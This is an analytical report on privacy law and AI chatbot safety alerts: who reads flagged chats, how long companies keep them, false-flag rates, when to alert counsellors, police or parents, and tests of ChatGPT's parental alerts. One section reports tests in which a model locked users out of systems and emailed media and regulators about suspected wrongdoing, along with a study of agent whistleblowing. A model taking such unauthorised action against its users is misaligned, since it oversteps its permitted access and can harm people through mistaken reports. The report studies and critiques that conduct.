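Patients can also request a list, called an accounting, of some disclosures made in the past six years. It includes reports to the police or to child protection authorities but leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and the clinic's ordinary operations. HHS's guidance page *Personal Representatives* explains that a clinic must also give the list to a patient's personal representative. A clinic that has reported a father to child protection should therefore decide whether he still counts as his child's personal representative before it answers his request.

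HIPAA lets a clinic report suspected child abuse to the responsible authority without the family's agreement. The conditions are stricter for adult victims, and under eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, the clinic must tell the victim about the report unless it believes that doing so would create a risk of serious harm, or unless it would have to tell a representative whom it believes responsible for the abuse.

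### What counts as an emergency

Both laws permit disclosure without consent in an emergency, but they describe the danger differently. FERPA requires an "articulable and significant threat" to someone's health or safety, and the school may then inform anyone who needs the information to protect that person. Under HIPAA, a clinic must believe in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a "serious and imminent" threat. The recipient must be reasonably able to help, and can be the person under threat. According to HHS, for example, a mental health provider whose teenage patient has made a credible threat may warn the parents, the school or the police.

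Suppose a student writes that she will kill herself after her exams, which are three weeks away. Her school could probably disclose this under FERPA, which doesn't require the threat to be imminent. A clinic would find it harder to justify disclosure under HIPAA, at least until the date came closer. Cheon and colleagues note that California's rule on disclosures by psychotherapists also expressly requires a serious and imminent threat. A clinician who expects the danger to grow can still call the student in, since treating her doesn't require an emergency.

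This part of HIPAA may soon change. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* describes a 2021 proposal to replace "imminent" with "reasonably foreseeable" and to exempt care coordination and case management from the minimum necessary standard. HHS published the final rule in November 2026. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, and clinics have until 19 July to comply. Anyone writing an alert policy for a clinic should check the final wording on both points, because a "reasonably foreseeable" standard would cover many more conversations than an "imminent" one.

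Officials largely defer to the people who make these decisions. The Department of Education will not substitute its own judgement for a school's if the school had a rational basis for its decision, given the information it had at the time. HHS's *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat* states that the agency would not second-guess a health professional's good-faith belief. This deference protects people who have to act quickly, but also makes an overreaction hard to challenge. HHS defers to a trained clinician, while the Department defers to the school, where the person deciding might be an assistant principal.

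HIPAA presumes that a clinic acted in good faith if its belief that a disclosure was necessary rests on its actual knowledge or on a credible statement by a person with apparent knowledge or authority. Software isn't a person, so a clinic that forwards an AI system's flag to the police without reviewing it may not benefit from the presumption. A clinician therefore has good reason to read the chat first.

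A narrower rule applies to past crimes. A clinic may help the police identify someone who admits to taking part in a violent crime that may have seriously injured the victim. It may not use this provision if it learned of the admission during counselling or therapy, or when the person asked for treatment of the tendency to commit such crimes. It is unclear whether a session with a clinic's chatbot counts as therapy, and patients who confess to a chatbot are unlikely to have considered whether it does.

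### Which role should see which part of a report

HIPAA requires matching classes of staff with categories of information, which amounts to drawing up a table. A school can do the same for its alerts, though FERPA doesn't require it. The table below is a proposal for a school's own chatbot and covers messages about self-harm, abuse or violence. In several cells, staff get less information than the law would allow. "Full chat" means the conversation that raised the flag, since nobody should receive the student's other conversations by default. Identity has its own column because some people need the student's name but not the text, or the text but not the name.

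| Role | Existence of a concern | Category | Excerpt | Full chat | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | If given a task | If the task depends on it | No | No | If given a task |
| Counsellor | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the excerpt is unclear | Yes |
| Principal | Yes | Yes | If the decision is theirs | No | If the decision is theirs |
| School police officer | In an emergency or a possible crime | The threat or crime only | Words about the threat or crime | With consent or a court order | In an emergency or a possible crime |
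| Parent | Yes, unless suspected of abuse | Yes, unless suspected of abuse | On request | On request | Yes, unless suspected of abuse |
| Clinician outside the school | With consent or in an emergency | With consent or in an emergency | With consent or in an emergency | With consent, if treatment needs it | With consent or in an emergency |
| Vendor reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearby messages only | No |

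A teacher usually has no part in responding to an alert. If the counsellor asks him to let a student leave class without questions, he needs to know only her name and that there is a concern. A biology teacher with scalpels in the lab may also need to know that the concern is self-harm. Reading the student's words wouldn't help either teacher respond and could affect how they treat or grade her, so teachers have no access to either text column.

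The counsellor has to talk to the student that day and judge how serious the danger is. She needs the name to find the student, the category to prepare for the conversation, and the excerpt to see whether there is a plan. She should open the full chat only when the excerpt leaves something unclear. In the example, an excerpt about cutting might leave out the sentence about the father, and a counsellor who phoned home without reading further could put the student at risk.

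The principal is responsible for making sure that somebody handles every alert. A list of open cases by category, without names, is enough for that. To decide something about a particular student, such as whether a threat justifies keeping him out of school, the principal needs his name and the relevant excerpt. The full chat might also mention vaping or a skipped class, which the principal can punish. If the excerpt isn't enough for a fair decision, the counsellor can add the missing passages.

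FERPA allows a school to ask its police unit to investigate a possible crime, and in an emergency to tell the officer whatever is necessary for someone's safety. The officer then needs to know what the danger is and who is involved. An exact quotation also helps, because a paraphrase can make a threat sound more or less serious than it was. The rest of the conversation may contain health matters that an officer can't treat, so access to the full chat should require consent or a court order. The officer should receive none of this information about self-harm when there is no immediate danger.

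Parents need to know which child an alert is about and what kind of concern it involves so that they can look after their child. The alert should not quote the chat, because a teenager may talk more openly to a parent who hasn't read it, and parents who want the text can use their right to inspect the record. If the record also covers other students, parents are entitled only to the information about their own child. FERPA doesn't require schools to send alerts, so a school can and should withhold them from a parent suspected of abuse. That parent still has the right to inspect the record, shown in the two "on request" cells, unless it has been revoked, and the school can't remove that right by changing its table.

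A clinician outside the school can receive a student's record only with consent or in an emergency. The clinician can't treat the student without knowing who they are and what the problem is, and the student's wording helps in assessing the risk. The clinician should receive the full chat only if it is necessary for treatment, since they can ask the student directly. If a clinic supplied the chatbot, its treating clinician could see all five items without further consent, subject to the access policy that HIPAA requires the clinic to have.

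To check whether a flag is right, the vendor's reviewer needs to see the flag, its category, the words that triggered it and enough nearby messages to tell a threat from a quotation, but not the student's name. The school can give each account a code and keep the list that links codes to students. HIPAA's rules on de-identified data allow a similar code, which must not be derived from information about the person. The method is imperfect because students often mention names in their messages. It also requires someone at the school who can look up a code at any hour.

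### Where access by role falls short

FERPA mostly lets each school define who counts as a school official. A cautious school might limit alerts to two counsellors, while another might write criteria that include coaches, volunteers and every company it has a contract with, and both could comply on paper. The log of disclosures that FERPA requires leaves out disclosures to school officials, so a student can't use it to find out which staff have read an alert about her. For an emergency disclosure outside the school, the school must record the threat and who received the information.

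Families also have little power to enforce FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a university employee overheard a conversation about a student's alleged sexual misconduct and reported him by name to the state agency that certifies teachers. The student sued and won damages from a jury, but the US Supreme Court ruled that individuals can't enforce FERPA through a federal civil rights suit. A family can complain to the Department of Education, which can ultimately withhold funding from a school with a policy or practice of improper disclosure, but one mishandled alert is unlikely to lead to that. Patients can't sue under HIPAA either, though HHS can fine a clinic. State law sometimes gives families and patients another way to seek a remedy.

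A more basic problem is that staff keep their roles all year but may need to read a particular alert for only an afternoon. A counsellor has a legitimate interest in the students she supports, but the software may also let her open an alert about a neighbour's son whom she has never met. In terms of contextual integrity, a counsellor is an appropriate recipient, but this access violates the transmission principle. FERPA's "legitimate educational interest" standard could exclude such access if schools applied it to each case. Many will find it easier to apply it to job titles because software usually assigns permissions that way.

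Assigning access by role also fails to account for conflicts of interest. HIPAA lets a provider set aside a parent's role when the provider suspects abuse, but a student might accuse the counsellor who receives the alerts. If alerts were sent by role alone, she would receive the accusation against herself. Schools need a second recipient for such cases, and the software has to identify the accused before it sends anything. It will sometimes fail, particularly when a student uses a nickname.

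A school can fix part of this by tying access to the case as well as the role. Only the people assigned to an alert could open it. They would enter a reason before reading the full chat and lose access when the case closed. In an emergency, any counsellor could override the restriction, and a colleague would check the reason the next day. HIPAA already provides for conditions on access, and nothing in FERPA prevents a school from adding them. These steps would cause some delay and give counsellors more paperwork, and counsellors may respond by entering a generic reason, such as "safety", every time.

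## Checking a flagged conversation and deciding what leaves the company

On a consumer chatbot, people working for the AI company may be the first to read a flagged conversation, well before an alert reaches a school and the school's access rules begin to matter. FERPA and HIPAA usually don't cover these reviewers, so the company's own policies largely determine what they see and how long the text is kept.

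### Who reads a flagged chat and how long the company keeps it

OpenAI allows a limited number of authorised staff and outside service providers to open users' chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It logs all access and requires staff to take privacy training first. Anthropic's employees can't read conversations by default. Designated trust and safety staff may open one when they need to enforce the usage policy, and users who send feedback can agree to share theirs. Google's reviewers include service providers' staff, and the company asks users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see (Google, 2026).

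These rules resemble role-based access in a clinic, but a clinic's access policy has to meet HIPAA's standard, while the AI company mostly sets its own standard. The company's access log is also internal, so a user normally can't find out whether anyone has read her chat.

Reviewers don't always need to know whose chat they are reading. According to Terms.Law, Google disconnects chats from the user's account before service providers' reviewers receive them. That suits quality checks, but for a safety flag, a second person would have to look up the name, as with the coded accounts proposed for schools. Removing the account name also doesn't remove what users have written about themselves. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recounts journalists' interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta. The workers routinely had access to identifying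 details, and the journalists identified at least one user from chats they were shown.

King and colleagues analysed 28 privacy policies, help pages and similar documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default, though for Amazon the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chatbot's interface. The companies typically leave business customers' chats out of training, so an employee's private account may expose her words to more uses than her work account does. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats, in Google's case only if the teenager opts in. OpenAI says parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can opt the teenager out of training.

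The table shows how long three of the companies keep consumer chats.

| Company | Ordinary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No fixed limit; up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Longer if needed for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |
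| Google | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed them, even if the user deletes her activity |

Meta sets no retention period and keeps information as long as it needs to for its products, its legal obligations or the protection of its own and others' interests. King and colleagues list only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI in their comparison as keeping chats indefinitely, but they also write that every company appears to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

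A flag can therefore greatly extend how long a conversation is kept. Under the retention periods for Claude in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a score can be kept five years longer than the text that produced it, so a user who wants to show that the score was a mistake may find that the text has been deleted. Anthropic can also use flagged chats to improve its safety models and advance its safety research, according to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) notes that the company may process flagged content even if the user has opted out of training. There is a good reason for this, since a classifier can hardly improve without examples of its own mistakes. But someone whose novel set off a violence flag gives the company more data, for longer, than someone whose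 chats were never flagged.

### How many flags are wrong

Most flags can be wrong even when the classifier is good. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a service's 1,000,000 users are at real risk of hurting themselves or someone else. A classifier flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. Reviewers then read every flagged chat and keep 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Users at real risk | Other users | Share at real risk |
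|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| After the classifier | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| After review | 810 | About 500 | 62% |

The false flags outnumber the true ones because the classifier wrongly flags 1% of a very large group and correctly flags 90% of a very small one. Review removes most of the false flags, but it means strangers read the chats of almost 10,000 people who were in no danger. Of the 1,000 people at risk, 190 get no report, because the classifier missed 100 and reviewers dismissed the flags for the other 90. At five minutes a chat, the reading would take about 900 hours. King and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at 700 million in August 2025, and with that many users the same classifier would produce about 7 million false flags.

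The share of reports that are correct depends heavily on how rare the danger is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, so one in a thousand is a plausible rough rate for self-harm. Planned violence is probably much rarer. If only 100 of the million users were planning an attack, the same classifier and reviewers would leave 81 true flags and about 500 false ones, so only 14% of reports would be correct.

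The companies' real error rates are mostly unknown. A 2026 analysis by Christakis, cited by Cheon and colleagues, found that companies largely did not disclose the criteria, volumes and error rates of their police referrals. A company could easily publish the share of flags that its reviewers dismiss. It could also ask recipients whether its reports were right. Missed cases are harder to count, because someone would have to read chats that the classifier did not flag. In the example, about one unflagged user in 9,900 is at real risk, so reviewers would have to read thousands of harmless conversations to find one missed case.

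A classifier can also miss an entire kind of danger because no category covers it. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 17 published sets of safety categories, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Egal and Taskin could reliably code 144 definitions, of which 104 described what a model produces, 25 what the user intends, and 15 the user's own state or the effect on the user. None covered a user who reports that someone else is hurting them. In the earlier example, software built on these categories might flag the 16-year-old's cutting but miss her accusation against her father. Companies may use unpublished categories for alerts, and those could flag the accusation, but nobody outside can check.

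Adding the missing category would create more false flags. Egal and Taskin point out that children often say things like "my dad yelled at me", and that a classifier sensitive enough to catch real disclosures would flag thousands of ordinary complaints. Most of the flags they examined were also designed to block or filter messages. Blocking the student's message would cut her off just after she had told someone.

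### When a report does more good than harm

The share of correct flags doesn't yet tell the company whether to send a report. It also has to compare what a correct report achieves with what a false one costs. Let B be the benefit of a correct report and H the harm of a false one, both measured against staying silent, and let p be the chance that the flag is right. The expected value of a report is then

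pB − (1 − p)H

and it is positive when

p > H / (B + H)

The values of B and H below are again illustrative. H is much larger for a police visit than for a counsellor's call, because a needless visit can end in an arrest or an injury, while a needless call means an awkward fifteen minutes for the user.

| Recipient | B | H | Chance needed | Chance after review | Send? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor | 9 | 1 | 10% | 62% | Yes |
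| Police | 9 | 21 | 70% | 62% | No |

Across all the cases reviewers keep, telling the counsellor gives 810 × 9 − 500 × 1 = 6,790, and telling the police gives 810 × 9 − 500 × 21 = −3,210, so the company should tell only the counsellor. Without review, it shouldn't tell even the counsellor, because 8% is below the 10% required. An alert system that skips review to save time needs either a far more accurate classifier or a recipient for whom false alarms are almost harmless.

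The 62% is an average, and reviewers can be more accurate by judging each case. If the tenant has bought a gun and written down when his landlord comes home, the chance that he is dangerous may well exceed 70%. If he has only complained about the rent in violent language, it is probably far below that. Stricter reviewers could also raise the average to 70%, but they would have to keep fewer than 3.5% of the false flags instead of 5% while still keeping 90% of the true ones. In practice, they would probably dismiss more true flags as well.

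People will disagree about B and H. Preventing a mass shooting is worth far more than 9 on this scale. With B at 200 and H still at 21, the threshold for the police falls below 10%, and a company could justify sending officers to nine innocent people for every dangerous one. The benefit and the harm also fall on different people. The landlord gains from a correct referral, while a user who was only venting is harmed by a false one, and adding the two together assumes that one person's safety can be traded against another's liberty. A company that uses the rule should at least set B and H before it has a frightening chat to review. The formula also compares reporting only with doing nothing, although the company can often do something less drastic, such as showing the user a crisis line or restricting the account.

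Reviewers and managers may also apply different thresholds. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account and some recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled them because the conversations did not meet a "higher threshold". Detection and review had worked in that case. If the company had written down the probability it required and its reasons, the employees and leaders would at least have had a specific standard to disagree about.

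Therapists have long faced the same choice. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI therapist that can report clients who may harm themselves or others. If it reports too readily, it breaks confidences needlessly, but if it reports too rarely, it fails people whom a human therapist would have warned. Clients may also be unable to tell how readily it reports, so even a well-chosen threshold could make them say less if they don't trust it. Register and colleagues don't propose a specific threshold, and they expect a good one to be hard to find because it requires detailed knowledge of the particular client.

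One option is to have the chatbot alert a human therapist, who then decides what to do. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* describes a disagreement about this arrangement. Some argue that the therapist should first explore the danger with the patient, and others that a delay could be devastating when a life is at stake. In the formula, asking the patient makes p more accurate, but waiting can reduce B to zero. Therapists would also have to be available at all hours, which their jobs may not include.

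Human review has another drawback that the formula leaves out. Register and colleagues suggest that some people who would never confide in a human therapist might accept help from software if nobody else could see what they wrote. A company that has people check flags makes fewer false reports, but it can no longer promise them that privacy.

### What a report should contain

Once the company decides to send a report, it has to choose how much of the conversation to include. A warning that quotes none of it gives the user the most privacy, but the recipient then has to trust the company's judgment.

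| Contents | Example for the tenant | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | "Please check on him today" | Call or visit, without knowing what to ask about |
| Category | "Possible violence towards another person" | Choose a suitable response, but not check the flag |
| Excerpt | The threat, the messages around it and the chatbot's replies | Judge how serious the threat is |
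| Full chat | Everything in the conversation, including his divorce and his drinking | Understand the background, and learn much that is irrelevant |

A warning without details suits a friend or relative, who knows the user and can ask how he is. OpenAI sends this kind of warning to the contact an adult ChatGPT user has chosen. The notification contains no chat details or transcripts, according to a policy that Cheon and colleagues reproduce. Sending the police a warning without details would be dangerous. Officers who know only that a man may be violent have to prepare for the worst, and without seeing the conversation they can't tell if he was quoting a film.

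An excerpt lets the recipient catch the company's mistakes if the company chooses it fairly. If the tenant wrote "obviously I'd never do it" two messages later, the excerpt has to include that sentence. It should also include the chatbot's side, which was missing from the file the sheriff's office received in the Florida case. A reviewer who has just decided that someone is dangerous will be inclined to pick the most alarming lines, so a colleague should check the selection if there is time.

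The police rarely need the full chat at first. Cheon and colleagues recommend that a company give them only relevant excerpts and the necessary identifying details, and that investigators use legal process if they want more. Reports of child sexual abuse material differ because the material is itself the evidence. OpenAI may include information about the user and the child in these reports, along with the illegal content.

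The companies' policies mostly set loose limits on what a report can contain. Anthropic's terms list a user's inputs, outputs and actions only as examples of what it may report, so they set no upper limit. Microsoft refers to "limited information", but Cheon and colleagues point out that this isn't the same as the minimum necessary. Either company might send much less than its terms allow.

The company should state in every report how sure it is and what it has not been able to check. For example, a counsellor who read that "about four in ten reports like this turn out to be false alarms" would know to start with a question. Recipients would also be less likely to treat the report as established fact merely because it came from a large company. The company would have to measure its error rate to write such a sentence truthfully.

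### Telling the user and hearing an appeal

A company can tell the user about a report before sending it, at the same time, or once the danger has passed. Each option has its own risks, and the best time depends on who receives the report.

Telling the user beforehand works well for alerts that lead to care. If an adult has chosen a contact and OpenAI's systems detect a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. Meanwhile, the user can call the contact himself, which may be better than any alert. But he may also stop writing, and then the company learns nothing more about his condition.

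In interviews reported in *A Matter of Trust*, children and adolescents with mental disorders understood that a therapist may have to break confidence if someone is in danger, but they wanted to be warned first. Most of those who described a breach had found out by chance, for example when a parent mentioned something that only the therapist had known. Some responded by withholding information or by telling their story strategically. These patients knew their therapists in person, whereas users may have less trust in a company to lose. The finding still counts against sending a secret alert to a parent, since the teenager will probably soon find out.

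Warning a violent user before referring him to the police could lead him to act sooner or destroy evidence. Cheon and colleagues therefore recommend telling him after the danger has ended. The company could delay or omit the notice if it would obstruct an investigation or increase the risk, but should record why. Google and Meta already notify users of government requests once an emergency is over, so they could do the same for their own reports.

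The user also needs notice to appeal. OpenAI can reverse a ban on appeal, but the recipient of a report has usually acted on it by the time the user contests it. If the appeal succeeds, the company could still send the recipient a correction, delete the classifier's score, and count the case as an error when it next adjusts the threshold. It should also give the user a copy of the correction to show an employer or school that has heard about the report. A different reviewer should hear the appeal, because the person who sent the report has an interest in having been right.

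### Whether people confide less when a company may report them

The possibility of being reported affects even users who never are. If users expect the police to see what they write, some may stop writing about suicidal or violent thoughts, and the chatbot then cannot direct them to help. The available evidence comes from other settings. Cheon and colleagues cite several studies, most of them about the June 2013 revelations that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a large scale.

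In a 2016 study, Penney found that traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Marthews and Tucker used a similar design in 2014 with Google search volumes for 282 terms in eleven countries, and found that searches fell for terms that people thought could get them into trouble with the US government. Neither study could assign surveillance at random, so something else that happened in mid-2013 might explain part of the decline, although Marthews and Tucker's comparison of sensitive with less sensitive terms makes that less likely. A survey that Penney published in 2017 is weaker evidence, because respondents were predicting their own behaviour. Most said that they would be more careful about what they searched for if they knew the government was watching.

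Research on suicidal patients is more relevant. In a 2019 study, Richards and colleagues interviewed people who had attempted suicide after a health care visit at which they had not disclosed suicidal thoughts. Their reasons for staying silent included fear of coercive intervention. Interviews can show that this motive exists but can't measure how common it is. The sample also leaves out people who spoke up and got help, some of whom may be alive because a clinician told somebody.

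These comparisons all have limits. Reading about terrorism is different from confiding in a system that replies, and a government has powers that an AI company lacks. People also behave differently with software. *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy* cites one study in which users reported mental health symptoms more openly to a conversational AI than to a human listener, and another in which they were more reluctant to disclose sensitive matters such as binge drinking. Register and colleagues describe "privacy fatigue", in which people who feel overwhelmed by protecting their information become less careful and disclose more. A new reporting policy could therefore silence some users without affecting others.

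Cheon and colleagues suggest surveying users on whether knowing about referral policies makes them less willing to seek help. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could tell some participants that a company may report serious threats to the police, tell others that it may alert a counsellor, and compare what the two groups then write.

The formula can take silence into account. Suppose that every report, right or wrong, makes other users less open, at a cost of C. The company should then report only if

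p > (H + C) / (B + H)

With C at 1, the threshold rises from 10% to 20% for the counsellor and from 70% to 73% for the police. With C at 6, the counsellor's threshold reaches 70%, so the company could not justify alerting even the counsellor at 62%. Nobody has measured C for chatbots, so a company is partly guessing whether it claims that its alerts do more good than harm or sends none because they might silence people. Clear rules about recipients may reduce C, because users have less reason to hide thoughts of self-harm if they know that a message about them will go to a counsellor and never to the police.

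### Reports that a model sends itself

The calculation so far has assumed that a person decides whether to send a report. A model with access to email could send one itself, and some models have done so in tests. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model had evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a command line, and an instruction such as "take initiative". The model frequently locked users out of systems and emailed the media and law enforcement. In one published example, it found apparent fraud in a fictional drug company's clinical trials and wrote to US regulators. Anthropic warned that such a report could be mistaken if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

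A later study, *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025), staged a range of misconduct scenarios and recorded whether models told outsiders without their users' knowledge. The rates differed widely between model families. Models reported considerably more often when the system prompt nudged them to act morally, and less often when the task was harder or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. Whether a model reports someone can thus depend on how a programmer phrased an instruction about something else, and the person it reports has no way to foresee that. The staged cases show what models can do, but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

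Developers have since written rules against unauthorised whistleblowing by models. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, bars them from adopting a goal of their own to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that a model might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. For now, it directs Claude to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as essentially ruled out, because the model's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel approved by someone with the authority to do so.

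The case for letting models report is strongest when there is no time for review. A model reads the message within seconds, whereas a reviewer may get to it hours later. It can also ask the user what he means, which a reviewer with only a transcript can't do. However, models may not ask. Egal and Taskin tested six consumer chatbots with five invented disclosures by children, and none of the 30 responses included the kind of open question that trained interviewers use when a child has told only part of a story. All six recognised the danger when a child described a named friend's abuse, but they did much worse when a child mentioned in passing being hurt. The test was small, and newer models may do better.

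Errors are the main argument against it. A model can use only the information it is given, and someone who wanted to get a colleague into trouble could plant false documents. If the model's initial assessments were no more accurate than the classifier in the example, 92% of its reports would be wrong. It may well be more accurate, but no developer has published a figure. One model may also serve millions of users, so a single flaw could produce thousands of similar false reports before anyone noticed.

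A model should therefore not contact outsiders on its own initiative. It can ask a follow-up question, give the user a crisis line, or offer to help him write to someone he trusts. A clinic's chatbot may page the nurse on call, because the clinic has chosen the recipient, told patients about the arrangement and made a person responsible for what happens next. Anyone who connects a model to email or a phone line for other work should specify which recipients it may contact about a user's conduct, and require a person's approval before it contacts anyone else.

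## Reporting to parents and to contacts an adult has chosen

AI companies that send alerts about teenagers mostly send them to parents. OpenAI started in September 2025 and Meta in July 2026, and Google was preparing alerts in November 2026. Most parents are well placed to help a child who is self-harming, but some are part of the danger, and the company usually can't tell which kind of parent it is alerting.

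### How parental alerts work

OpenAI sends alerts only to parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. The parent sends an invitation that the teenager has to accept, or the teenager invites the parent. According to OpenAI's announcement, its systems look for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews any they find. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. If the teenager ends the link, OpenAI tells the parent.

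OpenAI widened the triggers twice in 2026. Since 13 July, it has also told parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It says these notices should not cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. A parent who gets such a notice can lock away a gun the same evening, without anyone being arrested. In August, OpenAI added alerts about disordered eating. Torney and Radesky welcomed this as the right commitment in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, but asked for evidence that it works.

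Meta's alerts go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a dedicated AI system flags chats in which a teenager clearly refers to hurting themselves, and that a person reviews each one before Meta sends an alert. If the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta still notifies the parent. It launched the alerts in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and planned to extend them worldwide by the end of 2026. Meta is also building a way to alert emergency services when a chat suggests that an adult or a teenager is at imminent risk.

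As of early November, Google had not released its alerts to parents. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found the text for a banner in the code of Google's Android app. The banner would tell teenagers that Gemini will alert a parent if it detects chats about hurting themselves. Features found in an app's code sometimes never reach the public.

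| | OpenAI | Meta | Google (unreleased in early November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Linked ChatGPT accounts | Instagram supervision | Probably Family Link, Google's parental controls |
| Trigger | Self-harm, disordered eating, a ban for violence | Suicide or self-harm | Chats about hurting oneself |
| Human review | Yes, for self-harm | Yes, for every flagged chat | Unknown |
| What the parent gets | A warning that names the kind of concern | A warning without the exact message, and expert tips on raising the subject | Unknown |

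Meta's policy on unclear cases means more of its alerts will be false. Under the rule for sending reports, this policy is reasonable only where a false alarm does little harm, which is true of most families but not all.

Reports to parents don't protect teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's. Torney and Radesky asked how many families had linked their accounts, and warned that parental controls on social media don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. The families who do link accounts are also unlikely to be typical. Some have attentive parents whose children would have talked to them anyway, and others may have a controlling parent whose invitation the teenager was afraid to refuse.

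### The contact an adult chooses

Adult ChatGPT users can choose who receives self-harm alerts about them, such as a sister instead of a mother, or choose not to name anyone. A teenager can only accept or refuse a parent, and refusing may cause an argument at home. OpenAI also warns adult users before it alerts their contact, but it didn't promise teenagers the same warning when it announced parental controls.

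An adult's choice of contact can become outdated. Suppose a woman names her husband, and two years later writes to ChatGPT that she feels hopeless because he hits her and she can't see how to leave. An alert would go to her husband just when she is looking for a way to leave him. A company that offers this feature should periodically ask users whether the contact is still right, and let them change it without informing the person they remove. Its reviewers should also check whether the flagged chat describes the contact as a threat. These measures would help less if a violent partner had insisted on being named and regularly checked the settings.

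For most users, a practical choice of contact is someone who would answer the phone at night and could get to them. Users should tell that person in advance what to do if an alert arrives, because the alert won't include any of the conversation.

### Tests with invented teenagers

Two organisations tested ChatGPT's parental alerts in 2026 by posing as teenagers. One was the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until this year. Brinsa describes its test, which ran from 13 to 16 October, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The researchers set up one parent account and one teenager account in each of the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. They registered each teenager as 13, linked each pair of accounts and waited at least a day. They then asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each teenager's account,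 ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, and started a new conversation for every question.

The parents in the UK and Ireland got an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The parents in the US and Canada got no alert, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test ended. In a follow-up round, the researchers spent up to 20 more minutes pressing ChatGPT on each question it had first answered safely. During that round, the Irish parent got a second alert that OpenAI would temporarily pause the teenager's account. No parent got an alert about eating disorders.

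The researchers also rated 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, and 98 after the follow-up round. OpenAI's alerts depend on what the teenager writes, so they wouldn't notify a parent that ChatGPT had given dangerous advice. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that testers don't apply the method consistently across AI products.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) relays the group's claim that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. The researchers got three alerts from 120 questions and their follow-ups, so the claim is fair only if each conversation counts as a case. If each family counts as a case, half of the parents got an alert, and one alert may be enough to make a parent check on their child.

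The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes a larger set of tests, all run from the San Francisco Bay Area. Testers at the Institute, which belongs to the nonprofit Common Sense Media, created more than a dozen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played four teenagers: a 14-year-old asking for a plan to end her life, a 13-year-old who wanted to cut herself more deeply, and two girls with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert. When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Only some of the test accounts had been linked that long, and the Institute doesn't say how many.

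The Institute also ran its standard mental health prompts for several weeks on two accounts registered to 13-year-olds, one before OpenAI launched its teen version in August and one after.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to warrant a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message | Both within the hour of testing on the topic |

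The alerts after the launch did not show when the conversation had taken place, and OpenAI did not repeat them while the testers kept writing about the same dangers. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its linking process. The ratio in that headline is a poor measure, because almost half of the prompts called for no crisis resource and a parent does not need a separate alert for each of the other 251. The delays are more worrying, especially the three-day one.

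The Institute inferred from these results that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive history and not on how serious a message is. The alerts in the UK and Ireland count against this, because new accounts triggered them in only 15 minutes. OpenAI might handle countries differently, or it might have changed the system between September and October. The system might also simply catch some cases and miss others.

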